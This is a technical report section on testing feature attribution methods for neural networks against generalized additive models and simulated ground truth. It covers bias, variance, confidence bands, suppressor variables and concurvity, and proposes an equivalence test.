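Ignoring the offset is reasonable because it mostly reflects the baseline, but ignoring the scale is riskier. The networks' accuracy gives some idea of how large the errors in scale could have been. In one version of the simulation, four features had a coefficient of 0.1, four had 0.4 and four had 1. With straight-line effects and features of variance 1, the true function has a variance of 4 × (0.1² + 0.4² + 1²) = 4.68, and the noise has a variance of 1. A perfect model would therefore explain 4.68/5.68, or 82%, of the total variance. Koenen and Wright's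 networks explained 81%, which would have been impossible if they had shrunk all the effects by much more than 13%.

That calculation provides little information about the weak features, because a network that ignored all four would lose only 0.7 percentage points of explained variance. The correlations were lower for weaker effects. Koenen and Wright expected this even of a good method, because the networks had trouble learning those effects. The Shapley-based methods did slightly better than the others on weak and medium effects.

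The networks explained 60% of the variance for both the piecewise linear curve and the curve with jumps, while a linear model explained 38% and 20%, respectively. The networks clearly learned some of each curve's shape, but it is harder to tell how much they missed.

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that the simulation also had no correlated features or interactions. Under these conditions, Shapley values, integrated gradients and additive effects agree in theory. In their test, this agreement largely held after training and with approximate computation, at least for the shape of the effects.

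### Comparing a network's curves with a GAM's

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, included a GAM in such a test. They simulated 50,000 cases from an additive function of eight features and added two irrelevant features. Some of the curves are awkward, such as x log|x| and a full cosine wave. They trained a large network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a small network with a single layer of 8 units. They also fitted a tree-based GAM directly to the data.

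They explained each network with partial dependence curves and with curves from *distillation*, in which they fitted a GAM to the network's predictions instead of the outcomes so that its curves described the network. The table gives the root mean squared error of each set of curves when used to predict the outcome.

| Fitted to the data | Its own error | Error of distilled GAM | Error of partial dependence |
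|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.02 | – | – |
| Large network | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The curves of the directly fitted GAM matched the true curves almost perfectly. The large network's curves missed some of the more complex parts of the true curves, and the small network's curves looked noticeably different from them. Since the direct fit shows that a GAM can represent the true curves, Tan and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks. Distillation and partial dependence work differently but gave closely matching results, which supports this explanation.

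Without the comparison to a directly fitted GAM, a tester might have blamed partial dependence for the mismatch.

This is an unusually easy setting for the GAM. An error of 0.02 means the outcomes had almost no noise, and with 50,000 cases a confidence band around the GAM's curves would be very narrow. With a few hundred noisy cases, its curves could be as far from the truth as the large network's.

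### The true function first, then a fitted model

Another way to find the source of an error is to run the attribution method on the true function before running it on a trained model. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) did this for interactions.

Oh's method computes two effects for each feature. The *standalone effect* is the average change in the prediction when a pupil's value replaces the value in other pupils' records, which equals centred partial dependence. The *in-context effect* is the average change when the pupil's value replaces other pupils' values in the pupil's own record. The two effects are equal if the model is additive, but they differ if, for example, a tutor helps only pupils who attend class regularly.

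The test used eight features and eight functions, and most of the functions had known interactions between pairs of features. The method scored every pair for each function. If a function had two interacting pairs, for example, precision was the share of true pairs among the two highest-scoring pairs. Oh compared this method with second-order Shapley values, which give each pair its own score.

| Model explained | Precision: Oh's method | Precision: Shapley | Largest false interaction: Oh's method | Largest false interaction: Shapley |
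|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.069 | 0.042 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

The false interactions appeared in models trained on the purely additive function, and they are measured in standard deviations of the model's output. Oh's pair score is exactly zero in every sample if the model does not combine the two features, so random sampling can't produce a false interaction. The fitted models must have learned slight interactions that were not in the data. The neural network's were the smallest, perhaps because its output is smooth while the tree models' outputs change in steps.

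The loss of precision has more than one cause. Both methods were almost perfect on the true functions, which suggests that the fitted models introduce errors. But the methods also differed on the same networks, with precisions of 0.948 and 0.856. Oh attributes this difference mainly to sampling noise, which can hide a weak interaction when several are present. The same noise did almost no harm on the true functions because pairs without an interaction scored exactly zero. An attribution method can therefore be accurate on the true function and still add its own errors on a trained network.

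Friedman's H-statistic, a much older measure, did far worse. It gives the share of a pair's joint effect that comes from an interaction. Its precision was perfect on the true functions but 0.15 on the neural network, even though the other methods, when averaged over cases, always ranked the true pairs first. A likely reason is that the statistic is a ratio, so if neither feature has much effect, a tiny false interaction can make up most of their joint effect.

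Oh also labeled each feature in each case as, for example, *standalone*, *amplified* by the other features or *inactive*. The labels for the neural network agreed with those for the true function 95% of the time when effects below a tenth of the output's standard deviation counted as zero. With a threshold of a hundredth, agreement fell to 60%. The network had learned the larger effects well, but many of the smaller ones were wrong or estimated too noisily.

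### AGOP-IxG

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five attribution methods on classification networks. Katakam proposed one of the five, so the choice of test deserves a close look.

Each of the three simulated datasets has 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score that depends on a few features, and a case belongs to the class with the highest score after noise is added. In the linear dataset, the scores are weighted sums of five features. In the sparse dataset, the scores combine curves and products of five features, such as sin(x₀) + x₁² for one class. In the interaction dataset, the scores use six features, mostly in products, such as x₀x₁ + x₂.

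The proposed method, AGOP-IxG, is a variant of input × gradient. It collects the network's gradients over the training data and finds the directions in which they are largest. For a new case, it keeps the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, gives more weight to the strongest directions, and multiplies the result by the feature values relative to their means.

The table shows the average rank correlation with the answer key and, in brackets, the share of the attribution that went to irrelevant features.

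| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (7%) | 0.516 (24%) | 0.534 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (16%) | 0.511 (41%) | 0.466 (50%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 (25%) | 0.403 (45%) | 0.432 (53%) |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 (30%) | 0.400 (46%) | 0.431 (54%) |
| LIME | 0.696 (17%) | 0.358 (62%) | 0.230 (63%) |

AGOP-IxG had the best result in every column, although its lead over SHAP in rank correlation on the sparse data was tiny. It was also at least 350 times as fast as SHAP.

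Input × gradient has correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 with the answer key. The key is the input times the gradient of the true class scores, ignoring signs. Input × gradient applies the same formula to the network without approximation, so it describes the network correctly by the key's definition. Its correlations must therefore be below 1 because the network differs from the true scores.

One difference is that the networks used irrelevant features. On the sparse and interaction data, they reached 100% accuracy on the training cases, which they could do only by memorising noise, but only about 85% on new cases. Katakam scored only correctly classified cases, reasoning that a network may use the wrong features when it misclassifies a case. But this can also happen in cases it classifies correctly. In the linear data, 30% of input × gradient went to irrelevant features in such cases.

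The answer key can also overstate a feature's effect on the predicted class. Suppose a feature has weights of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 in the scores of the three classes. Raising it by 1 raises all three scores by almost the same amount and hardly affects which class wins, but the key still gives it a weight of 1.8 for the first class. The training labels depend only on differences between scores, so the network can fit them without learning the part common to all three. On the linear data, AGOP-IxG kept just two main directions, as expected if the network had learned little beyond the differences between the three classes.

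AGOP-IxG comes closer to the known effects by discarding part of the network's gradient. This helps identify which features matter in the simulation, but it may hide the network's real use of irrelevant features from someone who wants to know how the network reached its prediction. A separate test removed highly ranked features from two real datasets and retrained the network. The five methods performed almost equally, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset.

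### Different answer keys

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found the plain gradient to be the best method by a wide margin, the opposite of Koenen and Wright's result for the size of effects. They trained a network to predict whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

with each feature between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. On a measure of similarity to the answer key with a maximum of 1, the gradient scored 0.98. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

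The test compares each feature's attribution with the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. With a step of 0.01, this change is almost exactly the slope divided by 100, so the gradient was bound to score best. At the input (1, 0.2, 0.2), the first feature supplies 81% of the sum, measured from zero. But its sine curve is flat at 1, so it accounts for only about 1% of the changes caused by single steps. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero should therefore give this feature a large score, even though its reference score is almost zero.

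The answer key is computed from the trained network, so an attribution method isn't penalized for the network's errors. However, the key measures contribution no better than the gradient does.

The studies define the correct attribution differently, even for a single term. Suppose a feature x has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a true effect of x², and its value in one case is 1.

| Study | What counts as correct | Value at x = 1 |
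|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The centred curve, x² − 1 | 0 |
| Koenen and Wright | The term x², up to scale and offset | 1 |
| Katakam | Input × gradient, x × 2x | 2 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Change when x falls by 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Katakam and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues then rescale the values so that they add up to 1 across features.)

A SHAP value of 0 would be correct under Tan and colleagues' ground truth and consistent with Koenen and Wright's, which allows for the offset. Under Katakam's ground truth, it would miss the feature entirely. Only the centred curve can be compared directly with a GAM's component function and its confidence band.

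### Correlated features

Correlation between features makes it harder for a network to learn which one has the effect. Tan and colleagues showed this by altering a real dataset on bicycle rentals. They doubled the number of rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. A bump appeared in its curve for temperature, as it should, but also in its curve for "feeling" temperature, which they had not used to make the change.

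The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.988, so a network could fit the data about equally well with either one. If it used both, the second bump is correct. The distilled GAM may instead have split a single effect between the two curves. Statisticians call it *concurvity* when functions of some features can nearly reproduce a function of another, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. A GAM fitted to the altered rentals would have the same problem, and its confidence bands should be wide enough to show it.

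A model may also rely on one of two similar features and ignore the other. In one of Oh's tests, x₂ was almost a copy of x₁, and XGBoost relied mainly on one of them. Oh's method labelled x₂ inactive in 72% of cases. The label described the model fairly, but someone reading it as a statement about the data would wrongly conclude that x₂ contains no information about the outcome.

Correlation can make an attribution method look better. *Hide&Seek* (2026) includes a test with a *switch* feature that determines which other features affect the outcome. LIME identified the switch as important in 18% of cases when the features were uncorrelated and in 94% when their correlation was 0.8. SHAP's rate rose from 81% to 91%. This may be because a switch correlated with influential features also helps predict the outcome directly, which is easier to detect than its role as a switch. The figures come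 from a single run on each of three datasets, and some of the other methods' results varied a lot.

### Suppressor variables

A *suppressor variable* improves a prediction even though it is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need age to determine whether a patient's reading is unusual.

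*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest example. One feature is the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best model has weights of 1 and −1.

Suppose a school uses several versions of a mock exam, some easier than others, and assigns them at random. A pupil's mock mark equals the final grade plus a bonus that depends on how easy the paper was. The average grade is 11, and the average bonus is zero. A pupil who gets 15 on a paper that was 3 points too easy will get 12 in the final exam. The additive effects are +4 for the mock mark and −3 for easiness.

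Easiness has no correlation with the final grade. Whether −3 is the right attribution depends on the definition:

- A GAM gives easiness an effect of −3, because it describes how predictions change with easiness when the mock mark stays the same. Interventional Shapley values agree, as do integrated gradients with the averages as the baseline.
- If a feature may get credit only when it is statistically related to the outcome, the correct score is zero.

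*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses the second definition. In its experiments on simulated data with a linear structure, many popular methods gave substantial credit to suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived the scores algebraically for a problem with two features. Several methods could not give the suppressor a score of zero when the features were correlated. The methods that succeeded all used the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

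Using those correlations does not always remove the suppressor's score. If the final grade and the easiness bonus are normally distributed with equal variance, the conditional Shapley values for the same pupil are +1.5 for the mock mark and −0.5 for easiness, so the suppressor's score is smaller but not zero.

Most of this evidence concerns linear models. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the tests to neural networks trained on nonlinear problems, but it uses images. There seems to be no equally direct test of suppressors in networks trained on tabular data with curved additive effects, although such data would be easy to simulate.

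Suppressors are a particular problem when a GAM is the reference. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, point out that an optimal model, whether a GAM or a network, has to use suppressors. In the school example, a GAM and a network's SHAP scores would agree on −3, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that pupils with easier mock papers do worse in the final exam.

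For linear models, Clark and colleagues recommend the *activation pattern*, the covariance of a feature with the prediction divided by the variance of the prediction:

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the example, this value is 1 for the mock mark and 0 for easiness. Their method, PatternGAM, extends the idea to the curves of a GAM by fitting a separate model for each feature.

Activation patterns have the opposite weakness. If the school also recorded pupils' physics marks, these would probably be correlated with the predicted mathematics grade and get a pattern above zero, even if the model did not use them. A GAM's component function for physics would then be flat. Attributions meant to explain a network should be compared with the component functions, because these show how the model uses each feature, while patterns show only which features carry information about the prediction.

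## Separating network error, attribution error and sampling noise

If a tester plots a network's attributions for one feature next to a GAM's curve for the same feature, there will usually be a gap. At any value x, the gap is the sum of three terms:

A(x) − G(x) = [A(x) − N(x)] + [N(x) − f(x)] + [f(x) − G(x)]

A is the attribution curve, N is the network's actual effect, f is the true effect and G is the GAM's estimate, all centred in the same way. The network's centred partial dependence, averaged over every row of the data, can serve as N.

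The school's network learned a drop of 0.3 points for twenty absences, although the true drop is 1.5. Suppose the attribution software is slightly inaccurate and returns −0.4, while the GAM estimates −1.4. The gap is +1.0:

(−0.4) − (−1.4) = −0.1 + 1.2 − 0.1

The GAM's confidence band describes only the last term, the distance between the true effect and the GAM's estimate. If the band at twenty absences is −1.4 ± 0.2, it contains the true effect and excludes the attribution, even though the attribution nearly matches the effect in the network. The terms can also cancel. If the software had returned an attribution of −1.3, errors of −1.0 and +1.2 would have put it inside the band.

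| Term | Common causes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution error, A − N | Too few samples, wrong baseline or scale | Compare the scores with the network's own effects |
| Network error, N − f | Too little data, regularisation, random starting weights | Refit the network to see how much its curve varies; only a simulation shows the bias |
| GAM error, f − G | Noise, smoothing bias | Use the confidence band, if its assumptions hold |

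Measuring the first term does not require a GAM. Anyone who has the network can compute its partial dependence and compare it with the attribution curve, even on real data. (If the network has learned interactions between correlated features, the reference should be exact Shapley values instead, which are feasible for a dozen features or so.)

More data does not always reduce attribution error. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which a SHAP estimate for tree models converges to 4.25 as the sample grows, instead of the correct value, 1.5.

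### Intervals from refitted models

The second term needs its own interval. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's partial dependence curve as a statistical estimate, much like a regression coefficient. The true function gives the expected outcome at each combination of feature values, and the model's curve estimates the partial dependence curve of that function. If the true function is additive, its partial dependence curve for a feature is that feature's component function, up to a constant.

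A fitted model's curve can miss this target for two main reasons. The training procedure may be biased, so its curves are wrong even when averaged over many datasets. A single model's curve also differs from that average because it depends on the training sample. In an earlier version of the paper, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) name two more sources of randomness for neural networks: the starting weights and stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches of the data.

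To measure the variation, Molnar and colleagues refit the model m times on resampled data and average the m curves. Their interval at x is

average ± t × √[(1/m + c) × s²(x)]

where s²(x) is the variance of the m curves at x and t comes from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If every refit had fresh data, c would be zero. With a single dataset, the refits share most of their cases, and without c the interval would shrink towards zero as the refits multiplied, although they add no new data. Molnar and colleagues set c to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set, a rough correction from earlier work on prediction error.

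Suppose the school refits its network 15 times, each time on a random 63.2% of the pupils, and the estimated effect of twenty absences has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across the refits. The interval is ±0.11 points without the correction and ±0.35 points with it.

Molnar and colleagues tested 95% intervals on linear models, decision trees and random forests, using 100 or 1,000 cases from two simulated processes. Coverage was 95% when every refit used fresh data. When the refits resampled a single dataset, coverage was 33% to 59% without the correction and 80% to 98% with it. They recommend about 15 refits, because coverage got worse as they added more.

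These figures refer to the training procedure's average curve, which may not be the true one. One of the simulated processes contains the term −√(1 − x₂), with x₂ between 0 and 1. The best straight-line fit is off by 0.27 at x₂ = 1. A linear model finds nearly the same line in every large sample, so its intervals can cover the line well but miss the curve. Molnar and colleagues prove that partial dependence is unbiased if the training procedure is unbiased, but acknowledge that it is hard to test whether the procedure is unbiased and that regularisation introduces bias on purpose.

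One of their comparisons shows why centring matters. They fitted a correctly specified linear regression to 200 cases and computed intervals for partial dependence from the uncertainty in its coefficients. Those intervals had only 34% coverage, against 95% for the refitting method. The coefficient-based intervals leave out the error that comes from averaging the other features over a limited number of rows. In a linear model, that error shifts the whole curve up or down by a constant, so centring the curves over a fixed set of values would remove it.

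Refitting can change the interpretation of a curve. In data on 918 patients, the curve of heart disease risk against age from a single random forest had a bump around 50. Averaging the curves from 15 refits smoothed the bump, so Molnar and colleagues attribute part of it to uncertainty in fitting the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues computed similar intervals for a neural network that predicts mathematics grades. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than from the data used to draw the curve. The intervals were fairly narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and much wider outside that range, where there were few pupils. They used a conditional version of partial dependence, which averages over pupils who have a given Portuguese grade. Their curve therefore includes the effects of correlated features, so a GAM's component function would not be the right comparison.

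### How much of the error is bias?

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the expected squared error of a partial dependence curve more finely:

error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

The two model components belong to the second term of the gap, N − f. The two estimation components belong to the first term, A − N, because they come from computing the curve on a finite set of cases. For partial dependence, the estimation bias is zero if those cases are separate from the training data.

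They measured these components in three simulated settings:

- x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9.
- 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, a common test function with independent features.
- A physics formula for the interference of two waves.

Each setting also had two irrelevant features. Heiß and colleagues fitted GAMs with pairwise interactions and XGBoost models to 1,250 or 10,000 cases, and repeated every experiment 30 times. They carefully tuned one version of each model and deliberately overfit another. They got the reference curves by running the same estimation method on the true function with 10,000 fresh cases.

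The table shows the error of the partial dependence curve for x₁ in the correlated setting, for tuned models and held-out data.

| Model | Cases | Mean squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM with interactions | 1,250 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| GAM with interactions | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.012 |
| XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.004 |

Nearly all of XGBoost's error was bias. With 10,000 cases, its curves had a standard deviation of about 0.06 but were typically off by 0.42. An interval from refitted models would therefore have been narrow but centered on the wrong values.

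The likely reason is that, at a correlation of 0.9, tree models have to extrapolate to combinations such as a high x₁ with a low x₂. The GAM had terms of the right form, so it could extrapolate correctly. *Accumulated local effects*, an alternative to partial dependence, support this explanation. To compute them, one divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, averages the change in the prediction across each interval using only the cases inside it, and adds up these changes. For the same XGBoost models with 10,000 cases, the accumulated local effects had a mean squared error of 0.005, measured against those of the true function. For an additive function, they equal the centred component function, so they are a useful second summary of a network when features are strongly correlated.

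With independent features, more data did reduce the bias. For the parabola in x₃, XGBoost's typical bias fell from 0.175 with 1,250 cases to 0.043 with 10,000.

On the same function, Heiß and colleagues separated the variance between fitted models from the estimation variance for XGBoost with 1,250 cases. When they computed the curve for x₁ on the training data, the tuned model's total variance was 0.0217, of which 0.0209 came from differences between fitted models. Averaging a fixed model's predictions over more rows would therefore have reduced the variance very little. If a feature has no interactions in the fitted model, the estimation variance of its centred partial dependence is zero.

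Computing the curves on training data instead of held-out data caused no noticeable extra bias, even for overfitted models. Cross-validation, which here averaged the curves of five models, often had the lowest variance, especially when the models overfitted. However, an average over five models does not describe any one of them, so it is unsuitable for auditing a single network.

Heiß and colleagues did not include neural networks or SHAP values, and all three settings had few features. Networks extrapolate differently from trees and vary with their starting weights, so the sizes of these errors may be different for networks.

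### Intervals for SHAP, and missing data

Most of the available theory for SHAP gives an interval for one summary number per feature. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives large-sample confidence intervals for averages such as the mean absolute SHAP value. It also proposes a way to learn the whole SHAP curve, but its intervals don't apply to that curve. Such a summary can't replace a comparison of curves, because the mean absolute value would be the same if an attribution method got the sign of every study score wrong.

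*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also gives intervals for a single number per feature. In a simulation with 500 cases and five independent features, coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 86% to 100% and was lowest for features with no effect. Each coverage estimate comes from only 50 repetitions. The method uses conditional Shapley values, which differ from additive effects when features are correlated.

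Missing values add another source of error. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values in the affected features and filled the gaps in several ways. *Single imputation* fills each gap once, for example with the feature's mean. *Multiple imputation* creates several complete datasets with different plausible values, and the analyst pools the results. Golchian and Wright then computed intervals for partial dependence and for each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, using linear models and XGBoost.

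Single imputation made the intervals too narrow because it treats imputed values as if they had been observed. In most cases, only multiple imputation came close to 95% coverage. This was partly luck, because multiple imputation overestimated the variance, resampling underestimated it, and the two errors tended to cancel.

They also deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines. With mean imputation, the estimated effect of alcohol on quality was too small, because replacing extreme alcohol levels with the average flattened it. Its intervals were also narrower than those from the complete data. If a tester trains both a GAM and a network on data with such gaps, both curves may be too flat, and their agreement would be weak evidence about the true effect.

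### When a correct attribution falls outside the band

Now suppose the GAM and the attribution curve both give unbiased estimates of the true effect, with errors that are normal and, for now, independent. Over repeated samples, the GAM's estimate for seven hours of study has a standard error of 0.10 points. The attribution curve has a standard error of 0.15 points at the same value, mostly because the network changes from sample to sample.

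The GAM's 95% band extends 1.96 × 0.10 = 0.196 points to either side. But the difference between the two curves has a standard error of

√(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.180

The band therefore extends only 1.09 standard errors to either side, and the attribution falls outside it in 28% of samples. A tester who compares the models at ten values of each of ten features should expect about 28 of the 100 comparisons to fail, even if both models are unbiased everywhere. The correct 95% interval for a single difference extends 0.353 points to either side.

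A test that adds a band around the attribution curve and checks whether the two bands overlap is far too lenient. The bands would fail to overlap in only 0.7% of samples, so the test would miss many real differences.

The errors would be independent if the GAM and the network had learned from different pupils. Usually they learn from the same records. If the pupils who studied for seven hours happened to be lucky in the exam, both curves will be too high there. With a correlation of r between the errors, the standard error of the difference is

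√(0.10² + 0.15² − 2r × 0.10 × 0.15)

| Correlation between the errors | Attributions outside the GAM's band |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% |

The GAM's band has the intended error rate only if the correlation is 0.75. The correlation depends on the data and on both models, so the tester has to estimate it by refitting the two models together. A high correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence about the true effect, because the same pupils' luck shifts both curves in the same direction.

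### When a wrong curve stays inside the band

The opposite failure happens when the band is wide. Suppose a class has 15 pupils, with five each at one, four and seven hours of study, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of each centred effect is 1.1 points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.1 points to either side of the estimate. The true effects are −2.0, +0.5 and +1.5, and the GAM estimates them as −1.8, +0.4 and +1.4.

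A flat attribution curve at zero is inside the band at all three values. So is a curve that falls from +0.2 to −0.2, as if studying lowered grades. A tester who counted every curve inside the band as correct would accept both, and would be more likely to pass an attribution method when there was less data.

This matters in practice for the very wide EBM intervals of Fang and colleagues. To show that two curves agree, a tester has to show that the difference between them is small, not just fail to find a difference.

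### A proposed test

The test below is new and combines the ideas above. None of the studies described so far has run it, and its error rates are unknown.

1. Work out what the attribution method should return for an additive function, such as height relative to the mean for SHAP or the difference from a baseline for integrated gradients. Put the network and the GAM on the same scale and centre their curves over the same rows. If cases with the same feature value have different scores, average them.
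2. Before computing any attributions, choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The school might choose half a point.
3. Run the attribution method on a known function. A convenient choice is a smooth GAM fitted to the school's own records, with its curves treated as the truth. No network is involved yet, so any error comes from the attribution method or from a mismatch in step 1.
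4. Create artificial grades by adding noise to that GAM's predictions, and train networks on them. The true curves are known and the features keep their real correlations, so this shows the bias and variance of the networks. A fitted GAM's curves tend to be smooth, so some simulations should include an added peak like the study club's.
5. Return to the real grades. Draw pupils at random with replacement, fit both a GAM and a network to the resulting sample, and subtract one curve from the other. Repeat this several hundred times with new starting weights for the network. The standard deviation of the differences at each value is the standard error, and it already reflects the correlation between the two models' errors.
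6. Build a simultaneous band for the difference. For each refit, find the largest deviation from the average difference, in standard errors, over all values of all features. The band extends to either side of the observed difference by the multiple of the standard error that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.

In step 5, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of refits would be a mistake, because this uncorrected calculation gave coverage as low as 33% in the simulations by Molnar and colleagues.

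Step 6 corrects for the number of features and the number of values. The Bonferroni correction is a simpler alternative. With two features and three values each, the school has six comparisons, so each interval extends 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96.

The curves agree if the whole band lies within the margin of −0.5 to +0.5. They differ if the band lies entirely outside that margin at any input value. Anything else is inconclusive. Suppose the observed difference at seven hours is −0.1, with a standard error of 0.18. The Bonferroni interval runs from −0.58 to +0.38, so the result is inconclusive even though the two curves are close. With four times as many pupils, the standard error would be about half as large and the interval would run from −0.34 to +0.14, which is within the margin. The class of 15 could not show agreement, whatever its curves looked like.

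No theorem guarantees that resampling gives the right coverage for a neural network. The tester can check the coverage by applying steps 5 and 6 to the artificial grades from step 4 and counting how often the band misses the known average difference between the two procedures. Many repetitions of several hundred refits may take a lot of computation, but networks for small tables train quickly.

Refitting can't detect a bias that the two models share. If both flatten the study club's peak, their curves will match but both will be wrong, so step 4 includes a peak. A difference between the curves is also ambiguous on real data, because the network may have learned a real interaction.

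Steps 5 and 6 train a new network at every refit, so they test the training method. If the school already uses a network and wants to know whether that network's explanations are accurate, it should keep the network fixed and measure only the attribution error.

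## Real data, where the true effects are unknown

In design C, the true effects are unknown, so the tester uses the GAM's confidence band in their place. The band narrows with more data, but it may narrow around a curve that differs from the effect the tester wants to measure. This can happen if the true process contains interactions or if the data lack a relevant feature.

### What a GAM estimates when the truth is not additive

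With enough data, a GAM fitted by least squares approaches the *best additive approximation*, which is the sum of single-feature curves with the smallest mean squared distance from the true expected outcome. These curves are the main effects of functional ANOVA if the features are independent, but they can also absorb part of an interaction if the features are correlated. In a related result, *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that as soon as features are correlated, additive models can represent functions that functional-ANOVA main effects cannot.

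The function 2x₁ + 3x₂² + 4x₁x₃ from earlier shows how large the difference can be. Let x₁ and x₃ be standard normal with correlation ρ, and let x₂ be independent of both. A GAM can represent the first two terms exactly, so the difference comes only from 4x₁x₃. The derivation below is original to this report.

In the best approximation, the curve for x₁ equals the average of whatever the other terms leave over at each value of x₁:

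g₁(x₁) = E[4x₁x₃ − 4ρ − g₃(x₃) | x₁]

where 4ρ is the overall average of 4x₁x₃. Among cases with the same x₁, the product 4x₁x₃ averages 4ρx₁², and x₃² − 1 averages ρ²(x₁² − 1). The two features play the same role, so we can try the curve a(x² − 1) for both:

a(x₁² − 1) = 4ρ(x₁² − 1) − aρ²(x₁² − 1)

a = 4ρ/(1 + ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, a is 1.6, so the GAM adds a spurious curve of 1.6(x² − 1) to the estimated effect of each of the two features, although neither has a curved effect of its own. When x₁ is far from zero, x₃ tends to have the same sign, so their product tends to be positive. The GAM cannot represent the product, so it approximates it with a curve for each feature that is high at both ends.

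The band does not show this, because the GAM models the rest of the interaction as noise. The table shows what four methods would return for the term 4x₁x₃ at a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the share of the term's variance left after subtracting both features' curves.

| Method | Curve for x₁ | Height at x₁ = 2 | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 100% |
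| Average interventional Shapley value | x₁² − 1 | 3 | 45% |
| Accumulated local effects | x₁² − 1 | 3 | 45% |
| Best additive approximation | 1.6(x₁² − 1) | 4.8 | 36% |

All four curves are correct by their own definitions. With enough data, the GAM's band would exclude the other three.

### Concurvity

A GAM can also be hard to interpret when the truth is exactly additive. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions g₁, …, g_p, not all zero on the data, such that

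c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_p(x_p) = 0

in every case. Adding these functions to a GAM's curves changes the curves but none of the predictions, so the data cannot show which set of curves is right.

A table of correlations may not reveal that one feature can be computed from another. In a simulation by Siems and colleagues, x₁ is a standard normal variable, x₂ is its absolute value and the outcome equals x₂. The two features have a correlation of zero, even though x₁ determines x₂. A neural additive model trained on these data used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

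Concurvity in real data is usually only approximate, and a valid band should then be wide. Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models on California house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of strongly correlated features varied from one model to the next. For comparison, they plotted a spline GAM's curves with 95% intervals, which also showed a large variance. A wide band correctly reflects this uncertainty, but many different attribution curves would fall within it.

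Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by penalising correlations between the features' contributions during training. This made the California models more consistent, but their typical error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. Consistency is useful to someone reading the model, but it doesn't show that the curves are correct. When two features in a simulation were identical, the penalty pushed the model towards using only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. A reference curve trained with this penalty could therefore look more certain than the data justify.

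Software faults can also make the band the wrong width. In 2002, researchers found a fault in the GAM function of S-Plus, a statistics package. According to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, it could overestimate the effects of pollution and understate their uncertainty. A loose default rule for when to stop fitting caused part of the problem and was easy to correct. The variance estimates were a separate problem. Flanders, Klein and Tolbert (2005), in *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models*, report that these were as much as 50% too small in simulations. If the variance estimate is half what it should be, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time, even when the effect estimate is unbiased.

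Concurvity can bias the estimate as well. Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski (2003) found in *Exploring bias in a generalized additive model for spatial air pollution data* that the size and direction of the bias in a pollution effect depended partly on the nature of the concurvity. They expect the problem whenever a GAM for spatial health data includes a flexible function of location, since pollution also varies by location.

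### Missing variables and causal effects

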